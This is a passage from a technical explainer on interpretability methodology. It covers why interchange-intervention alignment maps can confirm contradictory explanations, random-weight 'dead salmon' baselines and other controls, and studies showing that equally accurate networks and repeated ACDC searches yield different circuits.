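Most of these assumptions are mild for a language model. Sutter and colleagues proved that the second holds with probability 1 for a transformer with random real-valued weights. The third can fail in theory, because a large vocabulary may contain tokens that no activation can make the most likely output, but it seems to hold in practice.

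Two explanations of subject-verb agreement illustrate the proof. In explanation A, the model stores the subject's number and uses it to choose the verb form. In explanation B, the model stores whether the subject and the noun nearest the verb have the same number. If they do, it chooses the form that matches the nearest noun; otherwise, it chooses the other form. Both explanations predict the correct form for all four combinations of singular and plural nouns.

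The map first gives every natural activation a code in which each coordinate alone identifies the input. For example, the code for "The key near the cabinet" could be (1, 1) and the code for "The keys near the cabinets" could be (2, 2). Either coordinate therefore determines every variable in both explanations. Such codes exist because there are countably many inputs and uncountably many real numbers.

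Copying the first coordinate from the plural sentence into the singular one gives (2, 1). Explanation A predicts "are", because the copied subject is plural. Explanation B predicts "is", because the two nouns match in both sentences, so the copied value changes nothing. No natural activation has the code (2, 1), so φ⁻¹ can turn it into any activation not already in use. One map turns it into an activation that makes the network answer "are", and another into one that makes it answer "is". The same network therefore gives Explanation A an IIA of 100% under the first map and Explanation B an IIA of 100% under the second.

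The full proof repeats this layer by layer and uses the spare coordinates to carry earlier variables forward. Because the map has to contain both the explanation's predictions and the activations that produce each answer, the agreement comes from the map. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

Measuring how far edited activations are from natural ones might not reveal such a map. In the proof, mixed codes are mapped to activations that no input produces, but these can be very close to natural ones. If the network scores one answer clearly above the others at a natural activation, it gives the same answer throughout a small region around that activation. Each such region contains more points than there are inputs, so a map could place all its edited activations in these regions.

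### Aligning networks that cannot do the task

The theorem shows that a perfect map exists but not that training will find it. Sutter and colleagues tested whether training finds one, using three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the activation as it is, so the researcher copies individual neurons. The second is a linear map, which DAS uses. The third is a reversible neural network (RevNet), whose layers have an exact inverse.

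The three-layer network compared two pairs of objects, a task also used in the original DAS paper. With the linear map, IIA fell substantially in the third layer for explanations in which the network stores whether the two objects in a pair are equal. With a ten-layer RevNet, IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers, so the apparent location of this variable depended on the choice of map. A researcher who used only the linear map might conclude that the later layers no longer store the variable in the same form. On a network with random weights, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

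For one explanation, that the model stores the identity of the first object, IIA stayed near 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues found that the RevNet could score above 99% on a training set of 1,000 examples, but no more than 55% on one of 1,280,000. They conclude that the RevNet was probably too small to learn the complicated map that the theorem describes.

The results on the IOI task are harder to reconcile with the usual reading of IIA. The explanation had one variable, the order of the names. Among Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, only the two largest learned the task. Yet a RevNet achieved perfect IIA on randomly initialised models of every size. It also aligned the explanation with the trained 31M and 70M models, though less accurately. These models violate the theorem's last assumption, so the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers.

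### Restricting the map

Sutter and colleagues discuss three ways to make the test informative again. One is to limit the map's complexity, or at least to report how IIA changes with it. Pythia-410M began to learn the IOI task at about training step 3,000, but an eight-layer RevNet map had nearly perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including the random starting weights. Maps with one or two layers reached that level only later in training, and the linear map came close only at the end. A score that needs an eight-layer map is weak evidence, because the same map succeeds before the model has learned anything.

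There is no theory of how complex the map can be before a confirmation stops being meaningful. Researchers who train probes have the same problem, because a powerful probe can learn the task itself, and they have not agreed on a solution. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss information that the network encodes in another way, but with no restriction on the map they can confirm any hypothesis.

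Another remedy is to test on new inputs. When the training and test sentences for the IOI task used different names, the learned map had a low IIA on the test sentences. Ordinary held-out sentences had not revealed this because their names also appeared in training. Testing with new names detects a map that has memorised its inputs, but it would not detect the illusory direction in Makelov and colleagues' three-unit network, which works for every input.

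The remaining option is to use a linear map and justify that choice with evidence from outside the alignment test. The theorem doesn't apply to linear maps, and in Pythia-410M the linear map's IIA followed the model's own performance more closely than the RevNet's did. Sutter and colleagues lean toward linear maps for this reason but say they can't justify the preference formally. The linear map's IIA was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

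### Random weights as a baseline

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability needs the same kind of check, in which the researcher runs the complete analysis on a network that cannot contain the mechanism in question.

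The paper's example uses a BERT model with random weights and 300 sentences from movie reviews. Several principal components of the sentences' token-averaged activations correlated with review sentiment (positive or negative) at the uncorrected 5% level. A probe trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance on held-out sentences.

Correcting for multiple tests should remove the correlations, but it doesn't address the probe's success. A random network still gives different words different vectors, so their average over a sentence retains some information about which words it contains. A probe can then learn that "terrible" tends to appear in negative reviews. Sentiment is indeed decodable, but this doesn't show what BERT learned in training.

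The suggested remedy is to use random networks as the null hypothesis. Suppose the trained network gets a score s, and k of m randomised copies score at least as high. A simple estimate of the p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (m + 1)

If a probe reaches 78% accuracy on the trained network and probes on 2 of 99 random networks do as well or better, p is 0.03. If the probes on random networks average 70%, the trained network's probe has an advantage of 8 percentage points over them, compared with 28 over guessing at 50%. For probing, the paper reports that its version of this test removes some false discoveries and substantially reduces the remaining effects.

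The paper describes beating a random baseline as a low bar. Two incompatible explanations of a trained network can both score higher on that network than on every random copy. The baseline is most useful for a method that involves a search, such as DAS with a flexible map, because the researcher can repeat the search on each random network and measure how much it achieves by itself.

### What other controls can catch

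A control task, introduced by Hewitt and Liang in 2019, tests whether a probe has memorised its answers. For a probe of grammatical number, the researcher gives each noun the same arbitrary label wherever it appears. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can predict them only by learning which noun has which label. If the probe scores 95% for grammatical number and 93% for the arbitrary labels, most of its success may come from memorisation.

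Arora and colleagues applied this idea to interventions by training them to make the model produce arbitrary words. For alignment maps, a researcher could use an arbitrary algorithm that gives the correct outputs, such as explanation B. If the map reaches the same IIA for B as for A, A's score is not evidence for A.

Amnesic probing uses random directions as a control for erasure, but they are a much less demanding test for patching. By the earlier first-order formula, patching along a random direction in a d-dimensional activation has on average 1/d of the effect of copying the whole state, or about 0.13% with 768 dimensions. Almost any direction that a search selects for its effect will have a larger effect than this, including an illusory one.

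*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several alternatives to randomising the whole network, and each addresses a different kind of false positive.

| Control | False positives it can catch | False positives it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | Scores due to the input, the architecture or the search | Rival explanations of the trained network |
| Random weights in one block | Results that do not depend on what that block learned | Properties that the block learned but later layers do not use |
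| Random rotation of the activation | Claims that individual neurons have a special role | Any false claim about a linear subspace, which a rotation preserves |
| Partly trained checkpoints | Scores that are high before the model can do the task | Properties that the model learns at the same time but does not use |
| Control task | Memorisation by a probe or alignment map | Properties that are decodable but unused |
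| Random directions | Effects that any edit of the same size would have | Directions that a search selected for their effect |

Makelov and colleagues' MLP with random weights is an example of the second control, and Sutter and colleagues' series of Pythia checkpoints is an example of the fourth.

### Equally accurate networks with different circuits

Non-uniqueness can also mean that two networks solve the same task in different ways. In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), He, Wu and colleagues examined this by testing every set of components instead of relying on a search. They trained 30 recurrent networks to report whether the number of 1s so far in a sequence was odd or even, and all 30 were 100% accurate.

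For each set of hidden units, they copied in the units' activations from a run on another sequence and recorded how often the output followed that sequence. They defined circuit size as the number of units in the smallest set for which this happened more than 90% of the time. Ten of the networks had a circuit size of two, nineteen had a size of three, and one had a size of four.

They then applied the method to the IOI task in GPT-2 small and in five models with the same architecture that differed from one another only in their random seed. In each model, they chose the 14 most influential attention heads and tested all 2¹⁴ = 16,384 subsets on 2,048 pairs of prompts. GPT-2 small needed three heads, while each of the other models needed two, although all six models were 98.9–99.8% accurate. (The published circuit has 26 heads because it also includes those that work out the answer. This test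 asks only which heads are enough to carry it.)

These results are a reason not to assume that an explanation of one network also holds for another with the same behaviour, but they are not evidence that a single network has several circuits. He and colleagues also tested every pair among all 144 heads. Exactly one pair met the threshold in each of the five seed models, so the smallest sufficient set in each model was unique.

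The circuit size can depend on the threshold. With a threshold of 95% instead of 90%, some of the five seed models needed two heads and others three. In one model, the size at this threshold changed from two to three and back during the second half of training. If a pair's success rate falls from 95.1% to 94.9%, the circuit size changes even though the network's computation has hardly changed. Researchers should therefore report the success rates of the best sets as well as the circuit size.

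### Different circuits with the same function

Researchers usually find circuits in language models with an automated search, and different runs can return different circuits. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such differences reflect different computations. Their main task was copying, in which the model should predict "D" after "A B C D … A B C". They divided the vocabulary into four bands by how often each token appeared in the training data, and added a control that sampled tokens by frequency.

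They used ACDC, an algorithm that removes connections between components if doing so has little effect on the output. They ran it three times for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits. The circuits for different bands contained different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. A researcher who looked only at structure might have concluded that Pythia copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

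Their functional tests did not support this conclusion. Connections that appeared only in the circuits for one band also improved performance on the others. A core of connections common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model larger than 70M parameters. In interchange interventions, the model could also use activations from one band in place of those from another. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement found the same pattern of structural differences and broad transfer.

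A positive control makes the negative result more convincing. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that six models used different components for the two rules. The same analysis detected a difference in both structure and function. But for the copying task, the smallest accuracy difference that the transfer test could reliably detect was about 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. The test also compared whole components, so it could miss differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

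ACDC removes connections one at a time, which may explain why it finds different circuits for the same computation. If two connections can do the same job, removing one has little effect, but the other then becomes necessary. Small differences between the prompts can determine which one remains. Repeated runs on the same band also produced different circuits. Makou and colleagues suggest running the search several times and keeping the connections that most runs select.

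The way researchers evaluate a circuit can hide these differences. Many studies keep all outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, including those the search removed. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

### Redundancy and ambiguity

Sometimes several explanations pass the same test because the network itself is redundant. In the OR circuit described earlier, either of two heads was enough to produce the full output. A researcher who finds only one of them has a sufficient circuit but would be wrong to call it the only one. Ablating both heads together removes the output, which supports a single explanation that the output requires at least one of the two. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this redundancy overdetermination and recommends more targeted interventions to reveal it.

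Explanations A and B of the verb are a different case, because they contradict each other about what the copied variable stores. If both pass, the test is too weak to support either. The researcher can restrict which explanations and maps she allows, or find an experiment where A and B predict different results. She has to choose the map before running that experiment, because she could otherwise adjust a flexible map to fit either prediction.

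According to a formal condition from He and colleagues, such an experiment can certify a claim only if every mechanism that would make the claim false produces measurably different results under the available interventions and recordings. In one of their examples, a recurrent network and a simple chain of units have exactly the same relation between input and output at a given delay. No number of input-output tests at that delay can distinguish them, but recording one internal unit does so with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

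But recording may not be enough. In another of their networks, two units are hidden from the researcher, and the recordings depend only on the product of those units' reliabilities. Reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 give the same data as 0.64 and 0.5, because both products are 0.32. Setting one of the hidden units directly distinguishes the two cases.

If more than one explanation still passes the test, whether that matters depends on the claim. For a control claim, Méloux and colleagues note that several explanations may be acceptable if each predicts the effect of an edit. A claim that one explanation is uniquely correct fails as long as an incompatible explanation also passes. If two explanations agree under every possible intervention, no experiment can distinguish them. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe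 the world differently but make identical predictions.
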